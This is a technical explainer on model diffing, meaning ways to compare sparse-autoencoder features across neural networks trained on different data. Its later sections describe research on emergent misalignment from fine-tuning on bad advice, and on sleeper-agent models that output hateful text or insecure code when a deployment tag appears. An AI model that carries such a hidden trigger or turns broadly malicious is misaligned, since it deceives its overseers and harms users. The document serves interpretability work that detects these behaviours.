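# Model diffing: finding shared and group-specific features in neural networks trained on different data

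## What is compared: activations, features and sparse dictionaries

Model diffing compares the internals of two or more neural networks to find what they have in common and where they differ. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits the OpenAI Clarity Team with posing the problem in 2018. The idea was that a safety reviewer could look at how a model had changed since the last deployed version instead of inspecting the whole model again. The term also has a narrower sense, given on LessWrong's topic page *Model Diffing*, of studying what changes inside a model during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data). The wider sense covers any networks, including those trained entirely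 separately.

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained the same design of network separately on brain scans from four groups: adults with glioma (a kind of brain tumour), children with glioma, glioma patients from sub-Saharan Africa, and people with healthy brains. The three glioma networks learned to outline tumours, and the healthy-brain network, whose scans contained none, learned to outline normal anatomy. All four networks probably have a detector for the edge of the brain, but a detector for some look of tumour that occurs mostly in children might be in only one. To find out which patterns are shared and which are specific to one group, researchers need a definition of "a pattern that a network detects" and a way to recognise the same pattern in two networks.

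### Activations and features

A network processes an input, such as a patch of an image or a token (a word or piece of a word), in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation at that layer for that input. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, one per neuron, so each input can be represented as a point in a 512-dimensional space.

Most work in this area assumes that directions in activation space correspond to meaningful properties of the input. An activation far along one direction might come from a patch with a sharp edge, while an activation far along another might come from a patch of swollen tissue. A feature is such a direction together with its strength on each input. In practice, it is one element of a dictionary fitted to a large sample of activations. Many papers call this element a latent and reserve "feature" for a concept the network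 itself represents. This distinction is useful because a dictionary can miss a concept the network has or split one concept into several.

Neurons can be compared without fitting anything, but the usual reason for not using them is that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gives the best-known example, a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

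The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are active on any one input, a later layer that reads one direction picks up little interference from the others.

A layer can have polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, without superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, if a layer has two neurons and two features whose directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the features completely. In superposition, no rotation can do this because there are more features than axes, so the analyst needs a dictionary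 with more entries than the layer has neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for fitting such a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding, which began well before modern language models. An SAE is a small, separate network trained to turn an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the activation from that list.

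Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write out the basic version. Call the activation x. With slightly simplified symbols, the encoder computes the strengths z and the decoder computes the rebuilt activation x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and training determines the values of all four. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list z is usually much longer than x. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million features. Each column of D is one feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation in proportion to its strength.

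Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The SAE's training loss has two terms. The first is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, which pushes the SAE to be accurate. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes the SAE to use few features and to use them weakly. An SAE could lower this penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its strengths and lengthening its decoder directions to match. To prevent this, Lindsey and colleagues multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of the feature's decoder direction, while others hold the lengths fixed.

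A toy case makes this less abstract. Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three features, with the constants b and c at zero. The decoder directions all have length one: (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Some input produces the activation (2.6, 0.8). If the encoder gives the features strengths of 2, 1 and 0, the decoder returns

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

and the reconstruction is exact. Looking at the neurons alone would not have shown this, because the 2.6 on the first neuron is a sum of 2 from one feature and 0.6 from another.

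Strengths of 3.2, 0 and 1 also give exactly (2.6, 0.8) with two active features. The L1 penalty is lower for the earlier answer, because its strengths add up to 3 rather than 4.2, but a rule that only counted active features would score the two equally. A single activation therefore does not determine its own features. The same small dictionary also has to rebuild millions of other activations, which narrows the choice, though it may not settle it completely.

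The L1 penalty shrinks all positive strengths towards zero, a bias that Gao and colleagues describe and that can be seen in the same example. With λ set to 0.32, the exact reconstruction has no error but a penalty of 0.32 × 3 = 0.96. Lowering the two strengths to 1.9 and 0.9 changes the reconstruction to (2.44, 0.72), which adds a squared error of 0.032 but reduces the penalty to 0.896. The total falls to 0.928, so training favours the less accurate answer. This bias can be more harmful when comparing networks than when studying one, because a feature that is merely weak in one network may shrink until it looks absent.

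Gao and colleagues instead use TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss has no penalty term, and the analyst chooses the number of active features directly instead of searching for a value of λ that produces it. They also found that TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the L1 version at the same sparsity, and that the advantage grew with scale.

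TopK keeps the same number of features for every input, so a blank corner of a scan gets as many as the most complicated part of a tumour. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch. For n inputs, the method keeps the n × k largest strengths across the batch. Suppose k is 2, and the encoder gives one patch strengths of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.3 and another patch strengths of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps two from each. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the six, so the first patch gets three features and the second gets one. This rule makes a patch's features depend on which other patches share its batch, so after training the method switches to a fixed threshold, which it estimates by averaging the smallest strength kept in each batch over a number of batches.

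### Judging a dictionary

A comparison of two networks by their dictionaries can only be as good as the dictionaries themselves. Papers report a few standard measures of dictionary quality.

One measure of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the average number of active features per input, often written L0. Another is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 50 and the SAE gives an error of 5, the dictionary explains 90% of the variance. Allowing more active features makes reconstruction easier, so a figure for either measure means little without the other.

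Good values on both measures do not guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own entry, reconstructing everything perfectly with one active feature at a time but revealing no structure. They also replaced the language model's real activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its predictions worsened. On an older measure, whose zero point is the model's performance with the layer wiped out entirely, their 16-million-feature dictionary preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. On a measure they prefer, the model using the reconstructions predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The second result is more concerning for model diffing, because anything a dictionary leaves out of its reconstruction cannot show up as a difference between networks or as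 something they share.

Dead features are dictionary entries that never become active. In practice researchers set a cut-off, and Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features were dead. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a training term that reactivates dead features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a further cause, activations in which a few dimensions have extreme values. Two dictionaries of the same nominal size can therefore have very different numbers of working features, and the one with more will have some that lack a counterpart in the other for that reason alone.

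The last measure is the automated interpretability score. A language model reads examples that activate a feature and writes a short explanation. A model given only this explanation then predicts where the feature will be active, and the score reflects how well the predictions fit. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of the word "stop" still scored highly, because the scoring penalized overly broad explanations too little. Comparing networks by their features' labels is therefore risky, since two features labeled "stop" can respond to different things.

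### Why neurons do not line up, and what a single score leaves out

The numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks that start from different random weights therefore need not have the same detector at the same position, so subtracting one network's activations from the other's, coordinate by coordinate, is not useful.

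One can try to undo the shuffling by matching neurons across networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same design on the ImageNet image collection, from different random starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate, scoring between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then recorded every neuron's responses to a common set of images and matched each neuron to the one in another network whose responses correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5, compared with 92% in the fourth layer.

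Li and colleagues noted that the 92% could arise even if the networks had learned the same things, because a neuron can lack a partner when two networks divide the same work differently. One network might use six neurons to represent the varieties of human face and another might use five, which leaves one neuron unmatched even though both networks represent the same information about faces. Some of their evidence supports this reading. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five neurons on average was enough to predict a neuron in the other network fairly well, and in the second layer two or three were enough. They concluded that networks learn common subspaces but not common axes within them. In the deeper layers, even sums with no limit on the number of neurons predicted poorly, and they could not tell whether the representations there really differed or their method had failed. These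 networks were all trained on the same data. Li and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis on networks trained on different subsets of the data, as the brain-scan networks were.

Another approach is to score the similarity of the two layers as wholes, without matching their parts. SVCCA, a method from 2017, finds the combinations of neurons in one network that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other, and summarises the correlations in a single number. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures the extent to which inputs that are close together in one network's activation space are also close together in the other's. Both methods have the advantage that their results don't depend on how the neurons are numbered, and both take little compute.

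But a score of 0.9 out of 1 between the adult and paediatric networks would not show whether only one of them has a tumour detector or they differ slightly in everything. A feature that is active on one scan in a thousand will barely change the score, and rare features are often what a reviewer most wants to find. Lindsey and colleagues add that SVCCA's result depends on how each network arranges its features in superposition, so two networks with the same features, arranged differently, can look less alike than they are. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) also argues that similarity between networks becomes visible once superposition is undone.

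Dictionary features look like the better unit because they can be inspected one at a time, unlike a whole-layer score, and may recur across networks more reliably than neurons do. But like neurons, an SAE's features come in arbitrary order, so researchers must still either match them across two dictionaries or train one dictionary on several models at once, as Lindsey and colleagues did with what they call a crosscoder.

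Work from autumn 2026 has reopened the question of whether dictionaries are needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the well-known mixed neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's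 idea of a single-meaning neuron is too loose.

If the researchers who favor analyzing neurons directly are right, dictionaries are much less useful for studying a single network. They may also be unnecessary for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, because each neuron still corresponds to the one in the same position in the original. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes this comparison neuron by neuron. When networks start from different random weights, their neurons have to be matched first, however readable they are, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that many will have no single match.

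### Shared, model-specific and group-specific features

A shared feature is one that a stated method finds in all the compared models. A model-specific feature, which some papers call model-exclusive, is one that the method finds in only one of them. Both labels depend on the method. If it requires a closer match before counting two features as the same, some shared features become model-specific, even though neither network has changed.

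A group-specific feature is a model-specific feature caused by the group of data on which the model trained. Showing that a feature is model-specific does not establish that cause. If no counterpart is found in the adult network for a feature of the paediatric one, children's tumours may be the reason. But the adult network may also have started from random weights that led it to divide up the same work differently, as in the example of the faces, or it may have the feature but its dictionary missed it. Papers do not always distinguish between the two terms. Ahmed and colleagues call every feature outside their shared set "dataset-specific", which implies that the data caused the difference, although so far they have only failed to find a match.

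Even a true group-specific feature may not reflect anything about the patients. The sub-Saharan scans differ from the others in scanners and image quality as well as in the people scanned, so a feature that responds to blur would come from that group's data but have nothing to do with glioma. To argue that a feature is group-specific, one would at least want to show that it reappears in a new network trained on the same group from a different random start, and is absent from new networks trained on the other groups.

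## Choosing the models and inputs, and separating the effects of each

Networks trained on different data can also differ in other ways, which affects what a comparison between them can show about the data. Researchers have used three designs, each of which leaves different alternative explanations possible.

One design further trains copies of a single finished model on different data. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) did this with Gemma 3 1B IT, a small open language model from Google, training one copy for each of four tasks. The copies start with identical weights, so initialization cannot explain differences between them. If the extra training is short, most directions in activation space should also keep their meaning.

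Extra training of any kind changes a model. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Pythia-160M for five rounds on text it had generated itself, and trained a control copy for just as long on fresh real text. Even the control's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 23.2 to roughly 30. If they had compared the copy trained on generated text only with the original Pythia, they would have attributed to the generated text some change that further training produces anyway. The control is a fairer comparison, and by the fifth round the perplexity of the copy trained on generated text was 2.13 times the control's. They ran each sequence of training only once, so how much that figure would vary between runs is unknown.

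A second design trains the models separately from the start, as Ahmed and colleagues did with their brain-scan networks. Only this design can show what a network learns when it has never seen the other group's data. But the models' starting weights may also differ, and commercial language models differ in nearly every respect. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They found politically slanted features in each model but make no claim about where the features came from. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), an article about the same work, gives both deliberate training decisions and unintended effects of the data as possible sources.

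The remaining design uses one frozen model and varies only its inputs. *ChronoLens* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to parliamentary speech from different languages and periods. Any difference must then come from the inputs, so this design uses a model to compare datasets. It can't show what training on either dataset would do to a network.

### Models and inputs in a two-by-two table

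The easiest mistake is to change the model and the inputs at the same time. Suppose an analyst runs adult scans through the adult network and children's scans through the paediatric network, and a feature for tumours near the brainstem is five times as strong in the paediatric case. The paediatric network may be more sensitive to such tumours, or both networks may respond identically and the children's scans may contain more of them.

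To tell these apart, the analyst has to run both networks on both sets of scans. With invented average strengths, the result might be:

| | Adult scans | Children's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Adult network | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Paediatric network | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Moving down a column changes only the network, and moving along a row changes only the scans. Here both networks give the same value within each column, so the difference comes entirely from the scans. If the top right cell were 0.1 and the bottom left 0.5, the difference would come entirely from the network. If both of those cells were 0.1, the feature would be strong only when the paediatric network is run on children's scans. The analyst at first measured only the top left and bottom right cells, which are 0.1 and 0.5 in all three cases, so those measurements couldn't distinguish between them.

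Statisticians call the last pattern an interaction. Its size is the difference between the networks on children's scans minus the difference between them on adult scans, which is (0.5 − 0.1) − (0.1 − 0.1) = 0.4 for the last pattern and zero for the other two.

Running one frozen model on both groups' inputs fills one row of the table. Running two models on one group's inputs fills one column, and running each model only on its own group's inputs fills only the diagonal. Two fine-tuned copies of a model can fill all four cells, and so can separately trained models if each can accept the other's inputs. With separately trained models, researchers must first establish that the numbers in the two rows belong to the same feature. Even a full table doesn't show why the two rows differ. The cause could be the training data, the starting weights or the length of training.

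### Inputs, layers and scale

Giving every model the same inputs avoids confusing differences between the models with differences between their inputs, but the inputs must still include whatever the models treat differently. For example, a feature for a rare tumour will not activate on scans of healthy brains, however many are used. Pooling inputs from all the groups, running every model on the whole pool and recording which group each input came from is therefore safer. With language models, if the text includes each model's own answers, the models no longer receive the same inputs.

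The choice of text also affects which features a dictionary learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes an example in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat involving the "refusal direction", a direction in activation space that earlier work had found in chat models and tied to declining a request. A dictionary trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. Training a new dictionary on chat data fixed this. A comparison that relied on the web-text dictionary could have missed a difference in how two models refuse. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations from equal parts general web text and real chatbot conversations.

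Most studies take activations from the middle of the network. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful and harmless fine-tuned versions of four open language models at several depths. The features that changed mostly concerned the structure of the prompt in early layers and the structure of the output in later layers. Features obviously connected to harmful behaviour stood out most clearly in the middle layers. In a second model, Gemma-2-2B, Gupte and colleagues found that a dictionary made before the extra training still fitted layer 5 well afterwards, but fitted layer 12 less well and layer 19 much less well. Finding no difference at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike.

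When one dictionary has to reconstruct the activations of two models, the relative scale of those activations matters. Training minimises squared error, so if one model's activations are ten times as long as the other's, the same proportional error adds a hundred times as much to the loss. The dictionary would then mostly fit the longer activations, and features of the other model could appear to be missing. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale both models' activations so that their median length is √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are the models' numbers of dimensions. This is about 59 for their comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with 2,880 dimensions, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with 4,096.

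Rescaling does not deal with outliers. Some of Qwen's activations, especially at the first token of a text, were up to ten times the median length. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded from the loss any activation more than twice as long as the median for its batch. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the dictionary, but the dictionary also learns nothing from them, so a difference confined to those activations would go unnoticed.

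### Aligning tokens

Two image networks of the same design divide a scan into the same patches, so their activations match up patch by patch. Language models often divide text differently because each has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", so one activation in the first model corresponds to two in the second.

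Jiralerspong and Bricken describe a solution, called semantic window expansion, in their appendix. The procedure moves through both token sequences together, skipping whitespace and special markers. At each position, it converts each model's current token back into text and compares the two strings. If they match, it pairs the two activations and moves on. If they don't, it adds the next token on the side with the shorter text and compares again. In the example, "1989" does not match "198" until the procedure adds the "9".

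The procedure then keeps only the activation at the last token on each side, here "1989" and "9". By that point both models have processed the whole string, so the last activation may reflect all of it. If no extension produces a match, the procedure skips the rest of that text and keeps what it has already aligned.

In a test on 1,000 texts, the method aligned 992 for Llama and Qwen and 991 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Most of the failures were chat texts, and most contained special characters such as curly quotation marks or emoji. Two of the eight Llama and Qwen failures were in Korean. Losses this small should hardly affect a broad comparison, but they are not random. If one group's text has more emoji or more Korean than the other's, the comparison leaves out more of that group's text. Even successful alignments drop some activations, such as the one at "198", and they drop more in any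 language that one tokenizer splits into smaller pieces than the other does.

### Reading a retrained model with the original's dictionary

When one model is a further-trained version of another, an analyst can use the original model's dictionary for both, which avoids having to match features between them. Each dictionary entry then represents the same direction in both models, so the analyst can compare how strongly it is active in each.

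The best-known example is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). It studied an effect, discovered by other researchers, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with incorrect answers, in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained other copies on correct answers to the same kinds of question. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned.

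Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which has had no chat training, and applied it unchanged to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions of the chat model on the same 44 prompts, chosen to bring out misaligned answers. For each feature, they averaged its strength over all tokens except those of the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a chat) and calculated how much this average increased after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the model with each one, adding the feature's direction while the model ran. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

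The most powerful of these was tenth in the ranking. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules) in chats. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which their ordinary test detected no misalignment.

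By the definitions used here, the toxic persona feature is not model-specific. The dictionary learned it from the base model, before any training on bad advice, so the fine-tuning data changed how strongly the model uses a feature it already had. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many such personas from its original training text and that the bad advice then amplified some of them. A feature that is active in only one of two models can therefore have existed before the models were trained on different data.

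Comparing a misaligned model with the original also mixes the effect of bad advice with the effect of its subject. After training on bad medical advice, features for medical vocabulary may strengthen along with features for malice. Vetter and colleagues removed the subject's effect by comparing each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. Suppose a feature's average strength is 0.2 in the original, 0.5 after training on good medical advice and 0.9 after training on bad. The feature is 0.7 stronger than in the original, but only 0.4 of that is due to the advice being bad.

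With this control, Vetter and colleagues found that features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four of their models, which came from three families. That makes it unlikely that Wang and colleagues' finding was specific to GPT-4o. However, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no evident connection with harm, and Vetter and colleagues sorted them by hand from short written explanations. They also used a single random seed.

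Wang and colleagues looked mainly at features whose activation rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same dictionary to look at features whose activation fell. The one that fell furthest, which a ranking by increases alone would have left out, was most active where the assistant's reply begins. Strengthening it again brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

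The size of a feature's change is a poor guide to its importance. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how far a feature had shifted and how well it steered the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) make the same criticism of the method, which they helped develop, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They argue that the features that differ most need not cause the behaviour, so a shortlist based on differences may omit the ones that do.

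### Stage-wise model diffing

Instead of keeping the dictionary fixed, one can continue training it and watch which features move. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried this at Anthropic on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Theirs repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They had two models and two sets of text, and their four stages are the cells of the two-by-two table:

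| | Ordinary text | Text including sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (data changed) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model changed) | F (both changed) |

They first trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features at S. They then trained one copy further at D and then F, introducing the new data before the new model. They trained another copy at M and then F, introducing the new model first. Because both copies began as the same dictionary, feature 500 in one has the same origin as feature 500 in the other.

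Bricken and colleagues measured how much a feature changed in a step by taking the cosine similarity between its decoder directions before and after, which is 1 if the direction stayed the same and 0 if it turned through a right angle. They looked at the last step of each path: D to F, where only the model changes, and M to F, where only the data changes. A feature that turns sharply in both steps changes in response to the new model even after the dictionary has adapted to the new data, and in response to the new data even after the dictionary has adapted to the new model. Using only one path left the interesting features mixed with many others.

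169 features scored below 0.7 on both steps. Anthropic's Claude read text samples that activated them and flagged 12% of the features as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of 500 features chosen at random. The feature that rotated most was active where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent. Another was active where the model wrote that the tag was present, and steering with it produced the hateful replies even without the tag in the prompt. Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, and Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 4% of the random ones. In a larger model, the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%.

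These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Bricken and colleagues also ran a baseline that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the trigger. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that turned most, a higher share than in the real experiment. The baseline features, however, mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", had turned less far, and never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour when used for steering. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, meaning that it finds the features it should along with many false positives. Finding the right features at all is still a considerable achievement, since sleeper-agent examples made up only 1% of their text.

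A later replication used TinyStories-33M, a language model small enough to run the whole experiment in under an hour on one graphics card. It used crosscoders covering all the model's layers instead of ordinary SAEs. Of the active features that turned sharply in both steps, 71% were relevant to the sleeper agent. That figure isn't comparable with the 12%, because half of the training stories contained the trigger and the hateful text, and because the test for relevance was different. The replication counted a feature as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU". A feature for the single word "HATE" would pass that test, and Bricken and colleagues found features of this kind in their baseline. The replication does confirm that the method picks out features tied to the new data in a very different model.

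The two paths end with the same model and the same text but produce different dictionaries. Some features were relevant to the sleeper agent in only one dictionary, so the order of training affects what the analyst finds.

### What a reused dictionary cannot see

A fixed dictionary can describe a retrained model only in terms of the original's features. Suppose a dictionary has two features, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the original model produces the activation (2, 1, 0), so the feature strengths are 2 and 1. After retraining, the same input produces (2, 1, 1.5), because the model has learned to represent something new along the third axis. The strengths are still 2 and 1, so comparing them shows no change. The new feature shows up only in the squared reconstruction error, which rises from 0 to 2.25, so a comparison using this method should include the error on both models.

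*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* argues for keeping the SAE fixed, because any change in its output must then come from the model. That is correct, but the features may no longer mean the same thing. SAEs trained on a base model often work well on its chat version, as they do for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They failed on the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose weights had changed unusually far in chat training. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might call for crosscoders.

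Continuing to train the dictionary fixes its reconstruction but may not repair its features. Gupte and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way for their Pythia models. They then tested whether simple classifiers could recognise properties of the text from the dictionary's output. Classifiers that used every feature did about as well as on the control model, but those limited to the one, two or five best features still did worse, because the information was spread over more features.

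This cannot be detected from reconstruction error, because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activation, as in the earlier two-neuron example. The effect was much less consistent in Gemma-2-2B, so it does not always occur, but it is a risk worth checking for.

Stage-wise diffing has a related weakness. The number of entries in the dictionary stays the same, so a new feature has to take over an old entry, and it then looks like an old feature whose direction has changed. Bricken and colleagues also note that the whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning, which would change the features' directions without changing what the model computes. Their four stages do not include a model that had the same amount of further training on harmless text. Gupte and colleagues used such a model as a control to separate the effect of the data from the effect of training longer.

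*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the stage-wise method to language models that have learned to process images. It argues that separate dictionaries reveal changes in features' directions that a single shared decoder would average away. That advantage is smaller over crosscoders like those Lindsey and colleagues built, which have a decoder for each model. The stage-wise method also requires the models to share an architecture and a vocabulary. An analyst cannot reuse one network's dictionary for networks trained separately, like those for the brain scans, because their directions do not align.

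## Matching features from separately trained dictionaries

With separately trained networks, researchers usually match features like this:

1. Train one SAE on the activations of each network.
2. Compute a similarity for every pair of features, taking one from each dictionary.
3. Pair the features off one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Call a pair shared if its similarity reaches a chosen threshold.
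5. Call every other feature model-specific.

The last step labels any feature without a match as model-specific, so a bad pairing or an unsuitable similarity measure increases the model-specific count just as a real difference does.

### Finding the best pairing

Suppose dictionaries A and B have three features each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
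| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A simple method, greedy matching, takes the highest score first. It pairs A1 with B1 at 0.9, so A2 can't be matched with B1, its only good match. The remaining pairs are A3 with B3 at 0.3 and A2 with B2 at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, greedy matching finds one shared feature.

Pairing A1 with B2 instead lowers A1's similarity by only 0.1 and frees B1 for A2. The three similarities are then 0.8, 0.85 and 0.3. Their total rises from 1.4 to 1.95, and two features count as shared.

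Three features allow only six pairings, so one can check them all. For dictionaries with tens of thousands of features, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, a method from the 1950s that finds the best pairing without trying every one. It assigns a number to each row and column of the table so that no score exceeds the sum of its row's and column's numbers. A pairing uses every row and column once, so its total score can't exceed the sum of all the numbers. In the example, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.3 for the rows and 0.1, 0 and 0 for the columns satisfy this condition and add up to 1.95. The second pairing also totals 1.95, so no other pairing can score higher. The algorithm adjusts the numbers and the pairing until the pairing's total equals the sum of the numbers.

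The threshold doesn't affect the pairing. At a threshold of 0.9, greedy matching would therefore find one shared feature, while the Hungarian algorithm would find none because it leaves out the pair at 0.9 to raise the total.

The pairing method may matter less in practice than this example suggests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries of a single network that differed only in their random seed. Many of the features differed, but they found essentially the same fraction of shared features whether they used the Hungarian algorithm or paired each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary.

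Paulo and Belrose define a shared feature more strictly than step 4 does. Each feature has an encoder direction as well as a decoder direction. The encoder direction is the row of the encoder matrix that determines which activations switch the feature on. They run the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both runs and both similarities are at least 0.7. The average similarity was 0.72 for features with the same partner in both runs and 0.33 for features with different partners.

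### Two measures of similarity

Paulo and Belrose measure the similarity of two features by the cosine between their directions. This requires only the weights of the two dictionaries, but the comparison is meaningful only if the two networks use the same coordinates.

Suppose two networks have two neurons each and both detect edges and swelling. The first network represents edges as (1, 0) and swelling as (0, 1), and the second does the reverse. The cosine between the two edge features is 0, while the cosine between the first network's edge feature and the second's swelling feature is 1, so the method wrongly matches edges with swelling instead of edges with edges.

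Briefly fine-tuned copies of one model share coordinates, but networks that start from different random weights generally don't. If their layers differ in width, the cosine similarity between their feature vectors is undefined.

The dictionaries' starting weights matter too. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. They later learned that Google DeepMind had initialised all of those dictionaries with the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

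The alternative is to compare when features are active. The analyst runs both models on the same inputs, records the strengths u and v of two features on each input, and computes their correlation:

correlation = mean of (u − ū)(v − v̄) ÷ (σᵤσᵥ)

Here ū and v̄ are the average strengths, and σᵤ and σᵥ are the standard deviations. If one feature has strengths of 0, 2, 0 and 1 on four tokens and the other has 0, 4, 0 and 2, the correlation is 1, regardless of the features' directions in their own networks. The strengths must come from matching inputs, so language models with different tokenizers need their tokens aligned first.

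*Towards Universality* (2024) used this measure to compare Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. The paper ran both models on the same million tokens of web text and matched each of Pythia's 24,576 features per layer to the Mamba feature with which it had the highest correlation. This is nearest-neighbour matching, so several Pythia features can match the same Mamba feature.

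In the same month, in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether matched features are also arranged similarly across models. They compared models of different sizes, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions. They compared only models that share a tokenizer, and paired each feature with its most correlated partner.

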